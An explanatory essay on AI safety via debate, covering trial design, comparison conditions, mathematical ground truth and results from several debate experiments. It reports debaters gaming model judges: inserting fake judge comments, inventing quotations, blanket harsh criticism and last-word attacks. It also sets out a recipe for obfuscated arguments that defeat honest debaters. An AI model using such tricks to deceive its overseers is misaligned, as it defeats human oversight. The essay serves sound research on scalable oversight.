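Specialist questions are more realistic, but few people can debate them, and many of those people have no practice arguing dishonestly. Irving and Askell suggest starting with artificial tasks and covering the different conditions in separate experiments. They acknowledge that this takes longer and may miss interactions between the conditions.

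### The assigned liar

In a trial debate, experimenters choose at random which debater must defend the false answer. Irving and colleagues' original design lets both debaters give the same answer, and strong debaters often will if honesty is the best strategy. That would be a good outcome in training, but in a trial the judge would have nothing to decide. Human debaters may also tell the truth out of habit, which AI systems may not share. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving described a version for specialists in which two experts first agree on the truth, and then a coin toss decides which of them can win only by lying.

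The rules for the liar and the order of play both affect how often the honest debater wins. In the digit experiment of 2018, letting the liar change the false digit during the game cut the honest debater's win rate from 88.9 to 74.4 per cent. When the liar could change the digit, the honest debater won 81.5 per cent of the time when moving second and 67.4 per cent when moving first. Carro and colleagues addressed the effect of order in their 2026 trial by having both debaters write at the same time and then showing each debate in both orders.

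In 2019, AI systems could not debate complicated questions in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judges. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which announced the proposal, pointed out that people can debate any question the researchers like. An all-human trial also needs no machine learning, so psychologists can run it.

### Why the debaters have to be good

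A trial is meant to measure how judges perform against debaters who are good at the game, so experimenters have to train the debaters before they measure the judge. If they change the task, they may have to train the debaters again or find new ones.

The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' study included 12 members of New York University's debating team. The researchers ranked everyone on leaderboards and revealed the right answer after each debate so that people could learn from their mistakes. A debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer, which is −0.32 for 80 per cent and −2.32 for 20 per cent. The judge scored the same logarithm for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Judges did best under this rule by reporting their actual beliefs and stopping when another round was unlikely to teach them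 much.

Even after all this, the researchers concede that their liars may have missed a strong strategy or given up too easily. Such mistakes are hard to find in a transcript, because a reader has to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

The same experiment illustrates how a poor liar makes a judge look good. In one condition, the language model GPT-4 advised the judge without an opponent and had to defend the false answer half the time. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it was lying and only 74 per cent when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model's clumsy lies gave it away, but that judges could never fully rule out a lie when it was honest. When people played the adviser, judges from the same group detected only 60 per cent of the lies.

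A weak honest debater makes judges look worse than they are. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. For a safety case, underestimating judges is less dangerous than overestimating them.

Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' strength by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which didn't know the right answer, picked the version it expected to be most persuasive. As the debaters became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. A trend like this is better evidence about future debaters than a single score. But picking the best of 16 arguments selects for persuasiveness much less strongly than training does, and the model picking them may miss tricks that work only on people.

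### The one-pixel debate

The cat-or-dog game described earlier meets most of the nine conditions but can still go wrong. Irving and colleagues built a website for the game, where the debaters can draw rectangles on a blank space that the judge sees. The debaters may write anything, true or false. Each may also reveal one pixel, which is always genuine.

In an example from Irving and Askell, the photograph shows a puppy in front of some bricks. Red says it is a dog and draws a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. Blue says this is the pointed ear of a cat. Red replies that part of the cat's head would then be in a nearby spot where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red points to where the edge of the bricks would have to be and says the whole area is one colour, and Blue resigns.

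Red wins without revealing a pixel. If Red had lied about a colour, Blue could have revealed a pixel to prove it. By not doing so, Blue admits that Red is right.

Photographs are convenient for trial debates because the experimenters always know the answer, the judge never does, and there is no shortage of photographs. But the judge can undermine the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest debater can describe what is in the picture, while the liar has to invent a consistent scene quickly. The judge will probably pick the right debater without weighing any arguments, and that result wouldn't show whether a judge could catch an AI liar that can invent details instantly. Irving and Askell were therefore wary of running a full version without more careful design.

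### Two debates about computer science

Researchers at OpenAI also held a few informal debates between specialists, with a layperson as the judge. One was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly by following fixed steps. BPP contains those it can solve quickly when it may also make random choices, as long as it is right at least two-thirds of the time. The debaters could cite a snippet of a definition on Wikipedia, but not a page that answered the question. To reduce clues from their behavior, the debaters wrote the whole debate with very little input from the judge in the room and then showed the transcript to other laypeople.

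The judge in the room decided in favor of the dishonest debater. Irving, the honest debater, told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had misunderstood his framing of the question early on. The experimenters had kept the judge mostly quiet, so Irving didn't learn of this simple mistake during the debate and couldn't correct it. For the rest of the debate, he seemed to be defending a harder claim than he really was. This one wrong verdict is therefore poor evidence that laypeople cannot judge such debates.

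In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates with N inputs can ever output "true". Red, the liar, said it takes about N² steps. Blue said it probably takes exponentially many, up to about 2^(N/2). For 100 inputs, the first formula gives 10,000 steps and the second about a million billion.

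Each debater could quote one genuine sentence from Wikipedia, and all their other statements could be lies. The judge asked for definitions, admitted that a lot of the argument was "over my head", and asked the debaters to find a simple claim to focus on.

Blue found a flaw in the algorithm that Red had invented. At each step, the algorithm moved a little amplitude from one state of the computer to another. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives the probability of a state, and Blue quoted a sentence from Wikipedia saying that the probabilities must always add up to 1. Blue made the objection in algebra, but it is easier to follow with numbers, and a judge who knows no quantum mechanics can check the arithmetic. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 are allowed because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If 0.1 moves from the larger to the smaller, both become 0.7, and the probabilities add up to only 0.49 +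 0.49 = 0.98.

Everyone who judged the transcript picked Blue. Irving and Askell offer the debate only as an illustration, and there are good reasons not to treat it as data. The question has no proven answer, so "correct" here means what the two specialists believed. The later judges could also read the first judge's questions and doubts about Red's argument, so their verdicts were not independent of the first.

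Letting the judge speak helps an honest debater correct the judge's misunderstandings, but it also lets a liar learn which ones to exploit. Irving still wanted experiments to give debaters as much information about the judge as possible. He argued that if debate is safe only while debaters know little about the judge, it may not stay safe with very strong AI systems.

### What to compare the verdicts with

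Judges who are right 80 per cent of the time might have done just as well without a debate, so researchers use several comparison conditions to test whether the debate helped.

| Condition | What happens | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge sees only the question and the possible answers | Judges already knew the answer or could guess it |
| Belief before the debate | The same person answers before and after reading the debate | The people who read debates were better informed to begin with |
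| Consultancy | One adviser, assigned the true or the false answer at random, tries to persuade the judge | Talking to any well-informed adviser would have helped as much |
| Double consultancy | Two advisers argue for different answers without seeing each other's arguments | Hearing both sides would have helped as much, without any rebuttals |

The apparent gain from debate can depend on whether it is measured against random guessing or against judges working alone. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. With debate they were right 88 per cent of the time, a gain of 28 points over judging alone and 38 over guessing. With consultancy they reached 78 per cent, so replacing the lone adviser with two opponents added about 10 points.

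Before-and-after comparisons can mislead when people start out worse than chance. Carro and colleagues balanced people with true and false general beliefs about each topic, so the debate group, which rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, had started below chance. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, they would still have gained almost 9 points. Their final score corresponds to 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. The consultancy group started at 51.25 per cent, so guessing could not have produced the same improvement in that group.

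Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a single system may learn to sound right without being right. They doubled the adviser's length limit so that judges could read as much per round as in a debate. But since the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge who always trusts it scores only 50 per cent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore suggests that consultancy is probably easy to beat. With a real adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same judge would score 90 per cent. The paper also tests "open" versions, in which the adviser or one of the debaters chooses its own answer. Its AI judges accepted that choice less often in debate than in consultancy.

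Consultancy may also make judges less accurate than they would be alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats it as a possible cause of automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's advice. Judges could then do better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than they would alone, and only a judge-alone condition would reveal this.

Double consultancy is a harder test. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an experiment with a model judge, double consultancy closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from hearing both sides, and much less from the rebuttals. However, a method for supervising stronger systems should make the judge more accurate as the advisers become more skilled, and double consultancy did not.

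### What AI debaters have changed

In 2023, AI debaters were still poor substitutes for human ones. In debates between copies of GPT-4, 35 per cent of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent in human debates. Michael and colleagues took about half a year to collect 413 debates and consultancies. By 2026, Carro and colleagues could generate 200 debates on 100 science and technology questions, using Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides.

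Skilled debaters are therefore no longer scarce, and AI debaters have no faces or voices to give them away. Their knowledge can exceed a lay judge's, so researchers don't need to simulate greater ability by giving them a text hidden from the judge. Comparisons are also easier to control. For example, in their detective-story trial, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged.

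Knowing more than the judge may not be enough, though. Kenton and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* as finding that, with untrained debaters and model judges, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

AI systems can also be reluctant to lie. Carro and colleagues expected that Claude, which its developer had trained to be truthful, might exploit ambiguous wording to drift towards its opponent's position, so they required each debater to stick to a general line on the topic. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to invent facts, so the side accusing an innocent suspect could mislead only by how it selected and interpreted the evidence. The debaters in these trials may therefore have been worse at deceiving judges than a system trained only to win would be.

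The largest remaining problem is getting debaters to argue as strongly as they can. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues gave their debaters instructions but did not train them to win. Kenton and colleagues did train theirs, and one side learned to win by writing at length, so trained debaters can argue very differently from untrained ones. Repeating this training with human judges would be hard, because it used eight verdicts from the model judge on every debate. Human attention also limits how long a debate can be. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of about 100 words, which may be too short to expose a subtle error.

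Debates written in advance also have the same fault as the P and BPP debate. The judges in both 2026 trials read finished transcripts, so no debater could notice and correct a misunderstanding. AI debaters could easily answer each judge's questions as they arise, but every judge would then read a different debate, and researchers could no longer test whether several people make the same mistake on the same debate.

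## Comparing verdicts with the truth in mathematics

The error rate measured in a trial debate is only as reliable as the answers used to check the verdicts. Those answers must come from outside the debate, and each possible source can introduce different errors.

### What certifies the answer

| What certifies the answer | Example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A program accepts every step of a proof | The formal statement may not match the question |
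| Answer key | The published answer to a competition problem | The key may contain mistakes |
| Hidden source text | A story that only the debaters can read | The text may support both answers |
| Author's solution to a puzzle | The culprit in a detective story | The clues may fit another suspect equally well |
| Expert consensus | What most specialists in a field believe | Specialists may share a mistake, as physicists did about the aether |
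| Later outcome | Whether a predicted event happened | A sensible prediction may fail by chance |

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Once a checker such as Lean accepts a proof, a mistake in the reasoning is extremely unlikely, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. But someone has to translate the original question into the formal statement that Lean checks, and that translation could be wrong.

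For example, (a − b) + b equals a for any two whole numbers. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. (3 − 5) + 5 is then 5 rather than 3, and Lean will accept a proof that the rule is false. The proof is valid but is about a different statement, so a trial that relied on it would count correct verdicts as errors. *FormalJudge* (2026), which describes a method for overseeing AI agents with formal verification, traces the method's remaining failures to the same step, the translation between ordinary and formal language. Formal verification can't solve this problem by itself. A person has to compare the ordinary and formal statements, which is usually much easier than checking the proof but still takes judgement.

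In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that machine-generated labels marking answers as correct or incorrect were often wrong. They corrected the labels for one set of olympiad problems and abandoned three other collections, one of them mathematical, because the answers were too poor.

In debates about a hidden text, verdicts are also checked against a kind of answer key. In the reading-comprehension trial by Michael and colleagues, the correct answer was the one the question's author had marked, so strictly speaking the trial measured how often judges agreed with that author.

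A mistake in the answer key looks like a systematic error by the judges, because every competent judge will disagree with the key on the same question. Researchers therefore have to re-examine the questions that most judges got "wrong". They should also re-examine some of the others, since the judges and the key may share a mistake. If they check only the questions that most judges got "wrong", every correction will raise the judges' measured accuracy.

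### A debate about prime numbers

Mathematics avoids most of these problems. Researchers can establish many answers with certainty and produce as many questions as they need, at any difficulty. They can also check whether each statement in a debate was true, and so find where the argument first went wrong. Irving and colleagues' method for counting primes is an example small enough to follow in full.

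Alice wants the judge to believe that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are actually 25. At each step she must say how many primes lie in each half of the range (or as near to half as possible), and Bob picks the half he disputes. The judge sees everything in the table except the true counts.

| Range | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
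| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 1 and 0 | 91 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. Bob says that 91 = 7 × 13, the judge does the multiplication, and Bob wins. The judge reached this verdict with six additions and one multiplication, without learning how many primes there are up to 100.

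Alice had no better strategy. If she had given the true counts for the first two halves, they would have added up to 25, and the judge would have caught her immediately. If she had put the extra prime in the lower half, Bob would have challenged that half instead. If she had claimed 24 primes instead of 26, the debate would have ended with her denying that some prime, such as 97, was prime. The judge could then have asked her to factor it, and she would have been unable to.

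The number of rounds in a debate grows very slowly with the size of the question. There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion, far too many for a judge to count, but a debate about that total needs only about 30 rounds, each halving the range in dispute.

But the verdict depends on Bob. If he disputes the wrong half, the debate ends with a true statement by Alice, and the judge will side with her. The verdict is then wrong even though the judge made no mistake. Because researchers know every true count, they can see that Bob was at fault and leave the debate out of the judge's error rate. They usually couldn't do this in a debate about research strategy.

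This game is too easy to be a useful trial. The judge's only likely mistakes are arithmetic slips, which are random and would average out. A useful trial needs debates that end in a step people might consistently misjudge.

### A lemma the judge does not understand

The judge in the prime debate at least knows what a prime is. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. (A lemma is a smaller result used in a longer proof.) Bob replies that this lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters have to narrow the dispute to a single inference, such as this one:

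1. A certain forgetful functor has, as its left adjoint, the free functor from sets to groups.
2. Every forgetful functor is unique.
3. Every left adjoint is unique.
4. Therefore the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Alice accepts the first three lines and rejects the fourth. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still decide against her, because the argument has the same form as one about everyday things. For example, if the village doctor is the mayor's eldest child, and there is only one mayor, who has only one eldest child, then there is only one village doctor. Alice also can't switch to attacking another line, because she has committed to the claim that the fourth line is the first mistake.

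A judge who doesn't understand the subject can still check whether a conclusion follows from the form of the argument, whether a debater has changed position, and whether a quoted definition is on the page cited. But the judge can't tell whether the statements both debaters accept are true, or whether a word means the same thing each time it appears.

The inference above has a problem of that kind. When mathematicians call a left adjoint unique, they mean that any two are interchangeable for mathematical purposes. Similarly, a locksmith might say that a door has only one key, even though three people carry copies. If "unique" in the fourth line means "exactly one", the conclusion doesn't follow and Alice is right. A specialist would notice this, but a lay judge would need a debater to explain it.

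Buhl and colleagues describe a similar danger in their safety case sketch. A debater might define a term one way in one sub-claim and another way in the next, so that a false argument looks valid. Judges who see only the end of each branch might miss this. Some debate protocols guard against it by letting debaters cross-examine each other, but prover-estimator debate, which the sketch uses, does not.

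The length of a debate is another difficulty. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this can be enough, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But they suspect that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

They were not sure that people could judge such debates at all, and expected the lemma example to leave readers uneasy. How the method fails matters a lot, because an honest admission that a question is too hard does no harm, while a successful lie could be disastrous. A trial can distinguish these two failures if judges are free to answer "I can't tell".

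### How well people check proofs without a debate

Studies in mathematics education suggest that people are not very good at judging proofs on their own. Their accuracy without a debate is a useful baseline for testing whether debate helps.

Annie and John Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four attempts by other students to prove the same elementary theorem about multiples of three. Fewer than half of the undergraduates' first judgements were right, which is no better than guessing. By the end of the interviews, after they had gone over the arguments again, about four-fifths were right. With only 32 judgements, the exact figures mean little, but the improvement suggests that some of the errors came from careless reading. A debater who points out the faulty line might correct such errors.

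Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Most of those who accepted the argument still accepted it after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

This is a problem for debate, which relies on good objections changing people's minds. It also complicates the ground truth, because some of these mathematicians may have understood the argument equally well but applied different standards for how much detail a proof needs. Researchers who ask judges whether a proof is valid must therefore specify the standard, or use only proofs that contain a plainly false step.

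### Training against a model judge

Since 2024, researchers have run many debates about mathematics with AI models as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* included mathematics among its tasks and found smaller gains from debate there than earlier work had with texts hidden from the judge. The largest training experiment is the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

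The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Alice wrote a solution, Bob argued that it was wrong, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself and did not change during training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share.

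The experiment compared debate with training without a critic, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training that rewarded correct final answers directly. At its best, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6 per cent of new problems, compared with 74.7 per cent for the model trained with debate and 77.3 per cent for the model rewarded for correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. Its gain of two points over training without a critic is modest, and the statistics overstate the certainty of that gain because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

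The later fall in accuracy without a critic matters more, because a developer who lacked the correct answers would not have known when to stop training. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its best.

The transcripts show how Alice misled the judge when there was no critic. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 60 per cent of the way through training she did so almost every time. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the judge was asked to choose between two solutions instead, the model learned to exploit the verdicts even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

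With a critic, Alice mostly stopped using these tricks, and the judge kept working through the mathematics step by step. Bob often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end of training he rarely conceded anything, because he got no reward for conceding.

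Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a reply improved the verdicts, though she too resorted to bold type, capital letters and accusations. The extra round did not improve the normal judge's verdicts.

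In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as before. This supports the hope that debate rewards honesty, but training only had to overcome a prompt. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

The most worrying result is that an honest debater may know the right answer and still be unable to convince the judge of it. The researchers used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for saying correctly whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether this judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

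The task made the judge's job harder because only the final answer counted. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number, so finding a false step didn't settle the debate. The judge then had to work out the answer independently, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. A trial that asks whether a particular step is correct would avoid this problem.

### When a critic helps

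In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to test debates without any training. One model proposes a solution and a second model, the critic, decides whether to agree with it, so neither model has to defend an answer it considers wrong. Debate beat an adviser arguing alone for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

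In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and once it joined in, the judge checked the solution much less often and merely summarised the critic's opinion. Because there were only five pairs, the researchers treat this pattern as a hypothesis. They also can't fully separate it from the effect of model capability, since the successful pairs included the most capable models.

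In June, Elasky and colleagues added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. In one of their logic experiments, a judge that accepted every solution was right 60.8 per cent of the time because most of the solutions were correct, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378. The table gives the mathematics scores. The first model in each pair wrote the solutions and arguments, and the second judged them.

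| Models | Judge sees only the solution | Solution and its author's defence | Debate with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate scored higher than a one-sided defence in every row, although the smallest pair's accuracy gain of 1.5 percentage points could be chance. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, however, debate helped only the first pair. For the other two, much of debate's apparent benefit arose because the one-sided defence lowered the judge's scores. When the researchers removed the replies and kept only the critic's opening statement, the weakest judge's score went back up to 0.625, the same as with no critic.

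Even the successful judges may have relied too much on the critic. The judge in the first pair had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because the critic tends to be wrong on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without scrutiny, although they had told it to check the solution for itself.

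### A judge can be mostly wrong and still be useful

A smaller training experiment shows why a judge's accuracy may not be the right thing to measure. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a Qwen model on competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, and they improved more than when it argued alone. But in the version with two statements from each side, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

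The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates it sometimes began by agreeing that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final statement, when the other side could no longer reply. The same trend appeared with a stronger judge, but later. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison.

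Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse, because training favours correct solutions as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and four-fifths of the solutions are correct, only 27 per cent of the verdicts are right. But a correct solution is still twice as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. A judge who accepted everything would be right 80 per cent of the time, but the system would learn nothing because correct and wrong solutions would be rewarded equally.

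The useful measure here is Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates. It is 5 percentage points for the harsh judge and zero for the judge who accepts everything. Elasky and colleagues also calculated it, after a commenter pointed out that macro-F1 can favour a judge for saying yes and no about equally often. By this measure, debate still beat the one-sided defence for two of the three pairs in mathematics.

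A trial with people should therefore report both acceptance rates. A high J is not enough for a safety case, because the few claims the harsh judge accepts might include the most damaging false ones.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) is unusual in including problems written for Lean. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side chose the arguments the judge liked best. They did this in place of training the models. On the Lean problems, adding a critic reduced the harm from solutions that merely appealed to the judge. Also letting the solution's author reply made the chosen solutions less accurate, although it helped on the other two kinds of task. Giving the author more time to think worked better than debate. The main experiment had only 28 questions across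 all three kinds of task, so it may be weak evidence about mathematics in general.

### What this says about human judges

None of these experiments used human judges, but they do show which tricks debaters discover under pressure and which rule changes discourage them. Human judges would probably notice fake judge's comments in a solution, but unlike model judges, they can get tired, feel embarrassed by unfamiliar notation or be reluctant to do a long multiplication. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models and had similar training, which could not be true of a human judge.

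The eight verdicts on each solution also can't replace verdicts from eight people. They all came from one model, so they keep all its systematic errors, just as repeated verdicts from Sam would keep Sam's.

No published trial appears to have tested human judges on debates about mathematics. Carro and colleagues mention none in their October 2026 survey of earlier work, and their own trial used scientific and technological topics. So no one seems to have made the comparison that Buhl and colleagues proposed for mathematics yet.

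The model experiments suggest that such a trial should test, above all, whether judges check claims or trust whoever sounds more competent. In a debate about primes, a dishonest Bob could say that 97 is not prime because it equals 7 × 14. A judge who does the multiplication gets 98 and rejects the claim. If judges often accept it, their correct verdicts in other debates may depend more on the honest debater's manner than on checking.

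AI systems now prove major open results and supply proofs that a computer can check, so hard questions with certain answers are no longer scarce. Researchers can take a statement they know is true but that is far beyond the judge's ability, and test whether the judge can find out from a debate that it is true. This is much closer to the intended use of debate than testing judges on problems they could solve by hand in an hour.

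Famous theorems are poor questions because judges may have read about them. The lemmas inside their proofs are better, since few people will know them and a long proof contains many. The trial also needs false statements. Changing a condition in a lemma may produce one, but researchers then need a second computer-checked proof, showing that the altered lemma is false. Lean's rejection of the original proof doesn't show this, because the altered lemma may still be true for another reason.

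The debaters would argue in ordinary language, so someone must still check that the wording the judge reads matches the formal statement, and for results this advanced that requires a specialist.

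## Comparing verdicts with known answers outside mathematics

Several teams have tested human judges on physics puzzles, short stories and factual claims. Debates didn't help people answer questions about stories in 2022, but they did in 2023 and 2024, with questions from the same collection. These results look contradictory partly because the researchers compared the debates with different things.

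### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an early series of trials in *Writeup*, an account of their work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of physics but little calculation. People played both debaters, with one defending the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one.

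Questions with known answers still caused problems. Videos showed the answer to a question about slinky springs, but the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation of why the springs behaved that way. Several other questions were underspecified, which the team noticed only when they were inventing false arguments and found a reasonable case for a second answer.

The researchers originally planned to show transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their verdicts with those of people who had seen no argument or only one. The workers tended to rush, but the debates still didn't work reliably when the team switched to clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one. The researchers then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They stopped collecting statistics and looked for ways a liar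 could win, changing the rules whenever they found one. Their trials therefore provide a lot of evidence about which tricks work on judges, but very little about how often they work.

The simplest trick was evasion. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a question of his own. To stop this, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, the debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's. The next round dealt with just one of those objections. The verdict on the last, narrow dispute decided the whole debate, as in the debate about prime numbers.

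### An iceberg with two meanings

Narrow disputes gave the dishonest debater a new way to mislead the judge, because a short claim can be ambiguous. In one puzzle, a block of ice with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the melted ice exactly fills the space the block displaced.

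The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the water spills over. To see why this is wrong, suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the bubble, which is entirely under water, has a volume of 500 cubic centimetres.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 400 cm³ | 900 cm³ |
| Air | 500 cm³ | 0 cm³ |
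| Total | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill, because the total displacement is unchanged. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. Whichever half of the argument the honest debater attacked, the liar could defend it by choosing the meaning that made that half true. Explaining this to a judge in 250 characters worked only sometimes.

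The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the liar as it was when it made the original statement, before anyone knew which part would be attacked. Here, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the air. If the copy says it covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air has left the iceberg and has not sunk with it. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

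An AI debater is easy to copy. For human debaters, the researchers proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer, or that both debaters could go back and replay it.

*Debate update*, which continues the account into 2020, lists further tricks and the rule that answered each.

| How the liar could win | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that together suggested something false | Debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
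| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays part of the score to choose the next topic |
| Claiming 99.99 per cent certainty when the honest figure was 98 per cent | Scores depend on the accuracy of the stated probabilities, not just on who wins |

The 99.99 per cent claim works because the event does happen 98 times in 100, and each time the overconfident debater looks slightly better.

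The team also became stricter about choosing judges, because online workers were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Candidates had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, since a judge who knew physics wouldn't need the debate.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

One trick still worked after all these changes. It appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about two pipes squirting water. She was sure that, without friction, the water from both pipes must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to conclude that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly certain that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where. Under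 the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent didn't point out a flaw.

This was an obfuscated argument, and Barnes and Christiano found a general recipe for making one. Suppose the liar has to defend a false claim, F. He picks a statement A that both debaters think has about an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

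If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the two are never both wrong.) The honest debater knows that exactly one claim is wrong, but not which one.

The liar can split each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, one of which is false. An honest debater who has to choose one will almost certainly choose a true one, so the judge will correctly find it true and award the debate to the liar.

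The verdict is wrong even though the judge has made no mistake. The same thing happens in the debate about primes when Bob disputes the wrong half of the range, except that Bob could always work out which half to dispute, while this honest debater can't work out what to dispute.

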